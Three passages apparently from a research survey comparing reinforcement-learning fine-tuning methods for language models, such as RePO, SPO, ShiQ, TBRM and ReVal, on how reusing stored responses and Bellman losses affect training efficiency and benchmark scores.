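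Policy-gradient methods can also reuse responses from a buffer. *RePO* (2025) extends GRPO by storing earlier responses to each prompt and computing advantages separately for the new and the stored ones. On Qwen3-1.7B, with eight new and eight stored responses per prompt, it increased computation by 15% and the number of effective optimisation steps by 48%. *Buffer Matters* (2026) describes BAPO, another method based on groups of responses, which keeps a replay buffer and updates the model that generates responses only at intervals. Bellman losses, however, permit reuse without importance weights or clipping.

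SPO's results separate the two explanations a little better. When trained only on fresh responses, SPO already had a higher pass@10 than PPO, so stored data cannot explain that lead. Adding stored data then raised pass@1 from 6.0% to 6.3% and improved pass@10 further. But besides the model's own programs, the stored data included solutions by people and by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and Cohen and colleagues had kept only correct ones. The improvement may come as much from the quality of these programs as from a loss that can learn from them. SPO still has a practical advantage, because PPO is not designed to use programs from such sources.

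In ShiQ's chat tests, every method trained on the same stored responses, and ShiQ did no better than CoPG, which needs no value estimate. TBRM's tests used each response for only one update. With the 7-billion-parameter model, TBRM's lead over GRPO on AIME24 was 1.6 points, compared with 2.7% for ReVal, which used a different model and training set. The figures are not strictly comparable, but together with the effect of more frequent replay, they suggest that a good part of ReVal's advantage comes from using each response more than once.
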